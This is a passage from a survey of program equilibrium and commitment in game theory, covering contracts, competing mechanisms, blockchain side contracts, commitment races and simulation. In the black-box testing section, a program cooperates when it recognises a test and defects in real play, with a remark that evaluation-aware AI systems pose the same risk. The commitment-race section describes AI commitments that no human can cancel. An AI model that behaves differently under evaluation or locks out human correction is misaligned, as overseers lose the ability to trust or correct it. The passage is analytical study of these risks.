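3. Write *g* in the template's blank. This is the finished contract.

The finished contract refers to the text produced by writing *g* in the blank of the template, whose code is *g*. That text is the finished contract itself, so the contract cooperates only with a copy of itself, and the infinite chain of conditions fits into one finite text. Howard's program does the same with quotation marks.

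Definable contracts can do more than programs, because a contract can be precisely defined even if no computer could always work out what it requires. A definable contract can't run forever without giving an answer, and it can depend on what another contract means instead of how it is worded. Peters and Szentes note that no program can recognise every other program that computes the same function. A definable contract can state "cooperate if the other contract is equivalent to this one", and this condition is either true or false, but a court may have no way to find out which. The reciprocal contract above doesn't have this problem, since any computer can compare two codes.

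Peters and Szentes prove that, with complete information and no randomisation, players can sustain a combination of actions exactly when it gives everyone at least their minmax payoff, also calculated without randomisation. With more than two players, the contracts they use punish a deviator only if exactly one contract differs from the expected text. If two or more differ, the remaining players still act as agreed. In the ten-player public goods game, two designers who drop out together would therefore get 3.4 each instead of 3.

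In the published version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) show that when players have private information, a central designer can generally sustain more outcomes than the players can by writing these contracts themselves.

### Institutions that compete

Several institutions may each design a mechanism for the same people. In the theory of competing mechanisms, the institutions are called principals and the people are called agents. A principal may not be able to read a rival's mechanism, but the agents can, because they deal with both principals.

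In *Mechanism Games with Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents* (Yamashita, 2010), each principal commits to do what a majority of the agents recommend. Suppose two shops want to keep prices high, and each promises three customers that it will charge whatever price most of them name. The customers name the high price to a shop if the other shop has made the same promise, and the low price if it has offered anything else. A shop that makes a different offer therefore faces a competitor charging the low price.

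The construction needs at least three agents. If one lies, the others outvote them, so no agent can gain by lying alone. With only two, conflicting recommendations would show that someone had lied but not who. *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms* (Peters and Troncoso-Valverde, 2013) proves that if there are enough players, competing designers can sustain every outcome that a central designer could, including those that use correlated actions and punishments.

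A majority rule makes honest recommendations stable but gives customers little reason to make them. If the other two customers agree, the third can't change the result, so they earn the same whether they lie or not. The three customers in the example are even helping to enforce a cartel against themselves, and they would all gain by naming the low price together.

If there is only one agent, there is no majority to consult. *Contractible contracts in common agency problems* (Szentes, 2015) considers several principals who deal with the same agent through contracts that refer to one another.

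### Side contracts

An institution with well-designed rules may still get the wrong outcome because the participants have made commitments elsewhere. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can publish a smart contract on it, which is a program that the network then runs automatically. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses the term side contract for a smart contract that acts for a player in some other game. A game is side contract resilient if its equilibrium stays the same when all players can publish such contracts.

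Two published systems for buying goods online have nearly the same purpose, but only one is resilient to side contracts. In the other, the seller can use a side contract to force a buyer who has received the goods to reject the delivery, and the buyer loses their deposit.

Their auction example has three bidders and two identical items. One item is worth 4 to bidder 1, 5 to bidder 2 and 6 to bidder 3, and everyone knows these values. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Bidders 2 and 3 therefore bid just over 4, and the seller earns about 8.

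Bidder 3 now publishes a contract. It bids two cents if both others commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 4 as before. If they comply, bidder 3 gets one item for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second:

| | Ordinary auction | With the side contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bidder 2** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Bidder 3** | 2 | 6 |
| **Seller** | 8 | 0 |

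All three bidders gain, so the others have good reason to comply. The total falls from 11 to 10.5, because the second item sometimes goes to bidder 1 instead of bidder 2.

The attack fails if the values are too far apart. If the item were worth only 2 to bidder 1, bidder 2 would get 3 from the ordinary auction and 2.5 from the lottery, and would refuse. More generally, let *n* bidders compete for *m* items, and let *v* be the value of a bidder who could win the ordinary auction by paying just over *r*, the highest losing bidder's value. If the contract reserves *k* items for its leader and chosen allies, this bidder prefers the lottery when

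*v*(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) > *v* − *r*, or equivalently *v*/*r* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

The leader can give the reserved items to the bidders with the highest values, who would otherwise be the most reluctant to take part. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if values are spread uniformly and there are many bidders, the attack almost always works as long as bidders outnumber items by less than about 53%. It also works against the system the Ethereum blockchain uses to charge for transactions, and against second-price auctions. Economists value second-price auctions because bidders do best by bidding honestly, but that result assumes bidders can't make binding commitments to one another.

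Landis and Schwartzbach show that checking resilience is PSPACE-hard in general, which is thought to be even harder than NP-hard, but that it can be done efficiently for two-player games in which both players see every move. They build on the model in *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), where players publish contracts in order and each contract can depend on later ones. One contract gives its owner the advantage of a leader who commits to an action first, while a second lets the leader commit to a response to whatever the follower commits to. Computing the best contract is infeasible in general.

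### Who commits first

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) shows that an institution can do harm by letting people promise payments to one another, and that the result depends on the order of the promises.

In these games, a sender knows the state of the world and advises a receiver, who chooses an action. Before the sender learns the state, the players can promise payments that depend on the state and the action. They can pay each other or burn money, meaning that they pay it to an outsider. Everyone can verify the state afterwards, so the promises are enforceable. In one example, two states are equally likely, and the payoffs are these, the sender's first:

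| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **State L** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **State R** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the sender always wants action 0, so the receiver learns nothing from its advice. The receiver averages 2 from action 0 and 1 from action 1, and therefore always chooses action 0. The sender gets 4 and the receiver 2, for a total of 6.

When both players make promises simultaneously, the sender promises to burn 5, and the receiver 12, if action 0 follows state R. The sender now prefers action 1 in that state, so it advises honestly and the receiver follows the advice. Nobody burns anything, but the sender averages 2 and the receiver 3, for a total of 5, which is lower than in any equilibrium of the original game.

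The sender can't escape the bad equilibrium by withdrawing its promise. Its advice would become worthless again, but the receiver's promise would still make action 0 too risky, so the receiver would always choose action 1 and the sender would get 0. If the receiver withdraws its promise, it gets 2 rather than 3, provided the players then ignore the advice. The bad equilibrium depends on that response, since honest advice could continue instead. Geffner therefore shows that simultaneous promises can add a worse equilibrium, but they don't have to lead to it, and the equilibrium with a total payoff of 6 survives in this game.

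The order of the promises changes both the worst and the best that can happen:

| Order of promises | Worst total in the example | Is there always an efficient equilibrium, in any game? |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | 5 or less | No |
| **Sender first** | 6 | No |
| **Receiver first** | 2 | Yes |

A sender who goes first can promise to burn money so that its own ranking of the actions is the same in every state. Its advice then reveals nothing about the state, so the receiver takes the same action whatever the state. In the example, this guarantees the sender 4, and the receiver can guarantee itself 2 by promising nothing, so the total can't fall below 6. In general, the total is at least what the best single action would give. But the best outcome may require different actions in different states, and a sender who goes first can't always achieve it.

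A receiver who goes first can promise large penalties for the outcomes it wants to avoid. These penalties can make an efficient plan stable in every game, but they can also support very bad equilibria. An institution should therefore let the receiver go first if it expects the players to find a good equilibrium, and the sender if it fears a bad one.

### Finding the best commitment

Even a player who commits first and knows everyone's payoffs may be unable to find the best commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to payments. One of their examples shows why the leader may need both:

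| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader's payoff is listed first. Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader instead commits to play Top with probability ⅓ and to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's actions then gives the follower ⅔ on average, so the follower is willing to play Left, which gives the leader ⅓ on average. A slightly larger payment would make Left strictly better for the follower. The leader can't get a positive payoff here by using only payments or only randomisation.

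A computer can find the best commitment efficiently when there are two players and no private information, but the problem is NP-hard with three players, even if the leader has only one action and can choose only the payments. This is because the followers play a game among themselves. The leader has to find the payments that allow the equilibrium it likes most, and there may be many equilibria to search.

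Shared randomness removes this difficulty. If the leader can also send the followers private signals that depend on its own action, the best commitment can be computed efficiently for any number of players. The signals recommend actions, and computing the best commitment is fast because the conditions for the followers to obey are linear inequalities. If a follower has private information, however, finding the best commitment is NP-hard even with signals and only one follower.

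## When does revealing a decision procedure hurt?

A commitment influences other players only if they can see it, but players who can see a strategy may also be able to exploit it. Readable code makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in other games it can hurt the designer who reveals it or the player who reads it.

### Matching pennies

Row and Column each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads with probability ½ and has an expected payoff of 0.

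Suppose Column's program can read Row's before acting. If Row's program is deterministic, however sophisticated, Column's program can predict which side Row will show and show the other, so Row loses 1 every time.

If Row's program instead tosses a fair coin while it runs, and Column's program can't access the result, reading the code doesn't help Column. The code shows only that heads and tails are equally likely, so Row still averages 0. If the coin is biased and Row's program shows heads with probability 0.6, Column always shows tails, and Row loses 0.2 on average.

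The coin toss has to happen inside the program. If Row's designer tossed a coin beforehand and submitted either "always heads" or "always tails", Column's program would see which. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) make the same point with rock-paper-scissors in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. A robot that chooses at random when it plays can safely reveal its probabilities, but a designer who picks at random between a rock robot, a paper robot and a scissors robot loses to anyone who inspects the one they send.

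A designer can therefore reveal everything about a good randomising program except the result of its draw, which must stay hidden until the other side has acted. If the program computes its "random" numbers from a seed in its own code, revealing the code also reveals the draw. Even a partial leak hurts Row, who loses 0.1 on average if Column sees the result of Row's toss one time in ten.

### Leading with a mixed strategy

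The fair coin is an example of a more general result. In a leadership game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and the other (the follower) plays a best reply after seeing the leader's probabilities but not the result of the draw. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that leading is an advantage when there is one follower. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as the player's payoffs in its correlated equilibria, in which players can use shared signals.

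The leader can always announce its part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is still a best reply, so if the follower plays it, the leader gets its equilibrium payoff. The follower may have other best replies that are worse for the leader, but in most games the leader can rule these out by adjusting its probabilities slightly.

The leader can sometimes do better than in any Nash equilibrium, as in this game (leader's payoff first):

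| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays Top because it is better whatever the follower does. The follower then does best by playing Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. The leader does even better by committing to play Bottom with a probability just above ½, because the follower still prefers Right and the leader averages almost 3.5.

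*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in two-player games without coincidental ties, a best commitment that doesn't randomise is always part of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader could do better by shifting a little probability to a more profitable action, which wouldn't change the follower's reply. So if the best commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, it must be mixed.

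The result applies only to a leader who chooses well what to announce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that others can adapt to an inflexible cooperative commitment and exploit it. Its example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, where some people blamed the "Endless Shrimp" offer for the company's bankruptcy.

Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The earlier game in which players 1 and 2 punish player 3 with a hidden coin shows why. Suppose the two punishers each gain whatever player 3 loses. If all three choose simultaneously and independently, player 3 loses at most ¼ on average in every Nash equilibrium. But if player 3 announces its probabilities, its opponents can use the announcement to coordinate. Player 3 then loses at least ½, and neither opponent gains by changing its strategy alone.

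### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In matching pennies, it's an advantage to read the other side's code. In Chicken it can be a disadvantage:

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row drives straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability ½ and gets 2 on average. Suppose Row's program reads Column's code, predicts what Column will do and plays the best reply. If Column's designer knows this, they submit "always drive straight". Row's program predicts this correctly and swerves, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 4.

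The political scientist Steven Brams used the term "paradox of omniscience" for cases where the player who can foresee the other's move ends up with the worse outcome. Thomas Schelling had described the other player's advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where a bargainer gains power by giving up the freedom to back down.

Row's foresight hurts only because Column knows about it. If Column expects an ordinary game and swerves half the time, and Row secretly foresees Column's move, Row gets 4 when Column swerves and 1 when Column doesn't. Row's average is then 2.5, more than the 2 Row gets in the mixed equilibrium.

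Row's designer can also submit a program that reads Column's code but doesn't play the best reply to it. Suppose Row's program swerves if it can verify that Column's program will swerve, and otherwise drives straight. Column's designer then gets 3 by submitting a program that verifiably swerves, and 0 by submitting "always drive straight". But if Column's designer has already committed to driving straight, the cars crash.

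### Commitment races

Each designer would therefore like to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that players who care only about the consequences of their choices may commit too early for this reason. Here, committing early means committing before learning what the other player has committed to. A program that finishes its analysis a year later can still win the race if it never looked at the other side's commitment and the other side did look at the program's.

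Suppose each designer in Chicken can either commit to driving straight without looking, or wait and read the other's code. If only one commits, that designer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash. If both wait, suppose they play the mixed equilibrium and average 2 each. This choice between committing and waiting is itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both designers use the same probabilities, each commits two-thirds of the time. Both commit in 44% of cases, and each designer averages only 1⅓, less than the 2 they would average if neither could commit early.

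Reasonable motives can lead to the same result. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into war. If they had learned about each other before committing, they could have chosen compatible commitments, but each had a reason not to wait.

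*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene to cancel it. This gives people a reason to delegate to AI systems and makes mistaken commitments harder to correct.

One remedy is for Row's program never to read Column's code, so that Column's designer can't influence it by committing first. But if neither program reads the other's code, the designers are back in the ordinary game, where the cars crash a quarter of the time in the mixed equilibrium. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed scheme can stop a slight conflict between two commitments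 from escalating into a disaster.

Another remedy is for a player to act as its past self would have committed to act if it had been wiser. Decision theorists call such a player updateless. It doesn't have to rush to commit, because it can work out later what it should have committed to. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this could prevent poorly thought-out commitments. But two updateless players would both ignore what they had learned about each other's demands, because taking it into account would weaken their bargaining positions. They would then be playing simultaneous Chicken again, and each would drive straight if it had expected the other to swerve.

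Row's designer could also use Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands. This deters an opponent who studies Row's program before choosing their own. But Row's program ignores early demands on principle, and DiGiovanni asks why Row's designer should expect Column's designer to be any more responsive. Column's designer may have committed to a high demand, believing that most opponents will give way. The rule therefore solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or responds to it.

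Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that both sides offer a series of compromises, each slightly worse for the other side than the last. DiGiovanni points out that an aggressive player might refuse to take part. If it expects the other side to back down without this procedure, it may fear that making disagreement safer would embolden the other side. The other side could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the aggressive player had refused.

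Two further remedies make commitments less final. Designers could commit only to a bargaining procedure and apply it to whatever both sides know when they meet, but different designers might choose different procedures. Alternatively, every commitment could stay provisional for a fixed period, after which each side confirms or withdraws its own. Both sides would have to agree to the waiting period in advance, and they might then race to confirm.

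How likely races are to end badly is a matter of judgement. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because fair demands are compatible with more opponents' demands. DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but objects to treating this as guaranteed.

### Paying to simulate the other player

In the games discussed so far, a player could read the other side's code without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

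In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI system manage it. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Without simulation, Alice walks out because the company would gain more from defecting than from cooperating.

Now suppose Alice can pay 7 to simulate the system. The players can't settle on honest behaviour and constant checking, because if the system always cooperated, Alice would save the 7 and trust it blindly. The company would then defect. In the new equilibrium, the system defects with probability 7%, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The probabilities balance:

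- By trusting blindly, Alice averages 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25. By simulating, she averages 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25.
- By cooperating, the company gets 25. By defecting, it gets 150 one time in six, which also averages 25.

Both are better off than if Alice had walked out, although walking out remains an equilibrium. If the cost of simulation falls, Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her five-in-six rate keeps the company indifferent. Instead, the company defects less often, and only 1% of the time when the cost is 1.

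Kovařík and colleagues prove a general result for games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could openly commit to an action. Except in games with certain ties, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

Outside this class, the effects vary. In a zero-sum game like matching pennies, simulation can help only the simulator. In the following game it can help only the simulated player. Row is the simulator:

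| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row plays Down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which Row simulates, Column plays Right and Row replies with Up. Row then gets only 1, even though simulating is optional. If someone pays Row to simulate, this becomes the only equilibrium. Paying a player to simulate also produces the paradox of omniscience in Chicken, where the only remaining equilibrium favours the simulated player.

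Simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first protects the savings with a random four-letter password. The second could try to guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess means prison, so they don't try and the business succeeds. If the second person can easily simulate the first's choice of password, they will steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

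Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to tell whether simulation helps. In one of their examples, both players benefit only if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that it isn't worth doing.

### When the simulator sees only probabilities

These results assume that simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied the case where it reveals only the probabilities, as when a player in matching pennies chooses by flipping a private coin.

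The trust game then loses its good equilibrium. In this version, Alice and Bob each get 20 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2. If Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates, he could instead submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the probability to about 83%, where trusting the robot is worth exactly 0 to Alice. She has already paid for the simulation by then, so the fee doesn't affect whether she trusts the robot. But if simulating can at best lead to a deal worth 0, she has no reason to pay the fee, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

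Private random bits therefore protect Row in matching pennies, but they ruin the trust game by letting Bob cheat a little without giving Alice a reason to refuse. More generally, when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The simulated player can adjust its response so that the simulator gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself anyway.

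Simulation can help again if Alice has a third option: trusting Bob partly without the robot knowing. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it doesn't, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob now has a reason not to lower the robot's probability of cooperating below about 88%, because Alice would then switch from full to partial trust. At that probability, full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is enough to cover the fee.

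In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise partly trusts him. Her average payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, compared with 0 each without simulation.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also find that this kind of simulation can help when players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. In some games that depend on privacy, both players do better with it than with simulation that reveals the exact action. In the password example, it would reveal that the partner chooses a password at random, but not which password.

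### Choosing whether to be open

Designers can often influence how easy their programs are to read. Bob might publish clear code and subsidise Alice's inspection of it, or deliberately make the code hard to read. Critch and colleagues note that the model of Kalai and colleagues includes this choice, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that the literature usually treats transparency as a fixed feature of the environment.

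In a two-stage version of Chicken, Row's designer already has a program that is either stubborn (it always drives straight) or flexible (it plays the best reply to whatever Column does). In the first stage, the designer publishes or withholds the program. In the second, Column chooses whether to swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program is stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
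| **Row's program is flexible** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

If Column thinks a withheld program is stubborn with probability *b*, driving straight is worth 4(1 − *b*) and swerving is worth 1. Column therefore drives straight if *b* is below ¾.

Suppose the two kinds of program are equally common. If nobody could publish, Column would drive straight and crash into every stubborn program. When publishing is free, the designer of a stubborn program publishes it and gets 4 instead of 0. Only flexible programs remain unpublished, so withholding a program reveals that it is flexible, as in the unravelling of private types. Column therefore drives straight against it.

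A refusal is less informative if some designers of stubborn programs have other reasons to withhold them, such as protecting trade secrets. Suppose 90% of programs are stubborn, but only half of their designers can publish. If that half publishes, 82% of the remaining programs are still stubborn, so Column swerves, and the flexible programs benefit because Column can't tell them from the stubborn ones. If instead four-fifths can publish and do, the share falls to 64%, and Column drives straight. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody publishes. Column still believes that 90% of programs are stubborn and swerves, so no designer gains by publishing.

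A designer's refusal to reveal a program suggests different things in different games, depending on which designers would have gained by revealing theirs. In Chicken, it suggests that the program will give way. In Alice's trust game, it suggests that the program will defect, because the designer of a cooperative program would want her to see it. In matching pennies, Column might suspect that a withheld program is biased, but can't exploit the bias without knowing its direction.

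Whether revealing a program hurts also depends on the program that reads it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC defects against a program it can't read, so a designer who expects to meet DUPOC should publish their program. CUPOD cooperates with such a program, so a designer can exploit it by hiding a program that defects. Two CUPODs with high length limits defect if they can read each other, but would cooperate if neither could.

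A company might also decide whether to be open before it writes any code. If it refuses, Alice should still walk out. The refusal can't reveal what is in a program that doesn't exist yet, but it leaves the company free to write one that defects.

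## How much must programs see of each other?

A company that keeps its code closed may still reveal something about it through test results or a shared software supplier. Programs that match texts or search for proofs need to see each other's full code, but programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with much less information.

With Howard's payoffs, Row gains 1 by switching from cooperation to defection and loses 2 if Column then defects too. If the switch lowers the probability that Column cooperates by *r*, Row's average gain is 1 − 2*r*, so Row doesn't benefit from defecting when *r* is at least ½. Column's program therefore has to react to a defection at least half the time, but it doesn't need a full analysis of Row's program.

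### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A third party, such as the institution that receives the programs, chooses a transparency map, which determines the belief each submitted program produces in its opponent. If every program produces the same belief, the beliefs reveal nothing about the submitted programs, and the designers play the base game. If each belief is certain and correct, the result is the usual program game.

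A program also needs a rule for acting on its belief. The simplest rule is to add up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and to cooperate if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose DUPOC assigns a probability of 85% to facing a copy of itself and 15% to facing an unconditional defector. It cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. At 0.8, an actual defector can exploit it, so DUPOC is no longer fully protected from exploitation once it has to rely on beliefs.

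Programs that ignore their input act the same however much they see of each other. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium under every transparency map, and better information can add other equilibrium outcomes but can't remove this one.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Some information makes no difference at all. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with one that looks the same to the opponent and plays any action they like. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

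1. Take any equilibrium of the program game, and let *x* be Row's best reply in the base game to the action Column's program takes.
2. Row's designer can submit a program that plays *x* but looks the same to Column's program.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action.
4. Row now gets the payoff of a best reply. Since no switch can be profitable in equilibrium, Row's original action was already a best reply.
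5. The same argument applies to Column, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, programs that ignore their input can reproduce any pure Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player who can deviate without being detected is enough to prevent cooperation. If Row can do this, Row defects in every pure equilibrium, and Column's best response is to defect too.

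This can happen in black-box testing, where Column can't read Row's code but can run the program on test inputs. If Row's program can tell a test from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that notice when they are being evaluated raise the same concern.

Tests can deter cheating if the program sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose Row's program never mistakes the real game for a test, recognises each test independently with probability 90%, and defects in any test it fails to recognise. Column cooperates only if the program passes every test. Cheating is worthwhile against six tests, which the program passes with probability 53%, but not against seven, which it passes with probability 48%.

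### Where cooperation begins

Duclaux and colleagues gave beliefs to the eight programs they had already studied under full transparency, to find out how much information programs need to cooperate. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got −1.

They used two families of signals. Two programs are hard to tell apart under behavioural signals if they act alike against most opponents, and under syntactic signals if few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. In both families, the belief about the opponent weights each program in proportion to *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *d* is its distance from the true program. Lowering *T* concentrates the belief on the true program. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. A signal with a level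 of 0.48 removes about as much uncertainty as narrowing eight equally likely programs down to three.

For each family, Duclaux and colleagues tried 101 levels of transparency, from 0 to 1, and nine levels of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium at each of the six caution levels from 0.5 up.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
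|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency because they cooperate only when they are certain.

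Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency: at 0.03 when caution was 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 when it was 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 when it was 0.9. In these ranges, partly cooperative equilibria existed, but populations kept cycling among four programs and cooperated about 20% of the time.

All these figures use the default assumption about the unresolved proof-length question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but with high caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. DUPOC would also act exactly like CUPOD against all eight programs, so the two could no longer be told apart by their behavioural signals.

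The thresholds also depend heavily on the rule for acting on beliefs. Under the default assumption, each of the eight programs produces a different belief as soon as transparency is above 0. A program could compare the belief it receives with the one a copy of itself would produce, and cooperate only if the two match. Two such programs would sustain cooperation at any transparency above 0, as long as no other program produced the same belief. The eight programs in the experiment can't do this because they only add up probabilities. Their thresholds measure how much information that rule needs, which is far more than cooperation itself requires.

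### When one number is enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, lets each program see only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. With a suitable measure, two programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least their minmax payoff. The number can even be limited to 0 if both programs are the expected ones and 1 otherwise. Each program then plays its part in the outcome if it sees 0 and punishes the other player if it sees 1. This works like the copy-matching program, except that something outside the programs makes the comparison. If the number is always the same, only the equilibria of the base game remain.

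Learning only whether the opponent is a copy removes about 18% of the uncertainty, by the measure used for the eight programs. This is well below most of the thresholds in the table but still enough for full cooperation, so which opponents a signal distinguishes matters more than how much information it provides.

The comparison can also be noisy. Suppose each designer chooses a threshold, and each program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If Row's designer lowers Row's threshold to 0.9, Row's program defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. Column's program defects 10% of the time. With Howard's payoffs, Row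 gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.2 from Column's, so it is no better off. Column's defection rate rises half as much as Row's, which is the smallest response that can sustain cooperation.

Learning to use such a signal is harder. In the paper's experiments, neural networks that started with random weights and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation if they had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

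### Players who expect a leak

People can sometimes detect one another's intentions, though they can't read one another's code. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls players translucent if they believe that a change in their own plans might lead others to change theirs. In the paper's example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward, and a firm that is sued pays a large penalty. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

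Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 20, and each firm expects the other to sue only in response to a leaked plan to sue. Then suing isn't worthwhile if the probability of a leak is above 5%. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other for the same reason. Unlike in program equilibrium, players in their model don't need to know anyone else's full plan, only to have beliefs about how the others would react.

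Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to social dilemmas. A player who intends to cooperate believes that each of the others would notice a change of mind with probability *α* and would then defect. Without such a discovery, the player expects each of them to cooperate with probability *β*. If cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, then cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth *βb* − *c* and defecting is worth (1 − *α*)*βb*. Cooperation is therefore a best response when

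*αβb* ≥ *c*.

In Howard's game, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *αβ* must be at least ½. For example, a player who expects cooperation with 80% probability will cooperate if they think a change of mind would show at least 62.5% of the time.

In the earlier public goods game with ten players, keeping the unit saves a player 0.7. On average it also leads 9*αβ* of the others to withhold theirs, and each withheld unit costs the player 0.3. Contributing is a best response if

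2.7*αβ* ≥ 0.7.

With *β* at 80%, *α* has to be at least 32%. With a hundred players and the same return per unit, an *α* of 3% is enough, because many more people might notice. Larger groups therefore make cooperation easier here, whereas they made it harder for programs that all had to match or prove the same thing. Contributions in laboratory experiments do tend to rise with group size.

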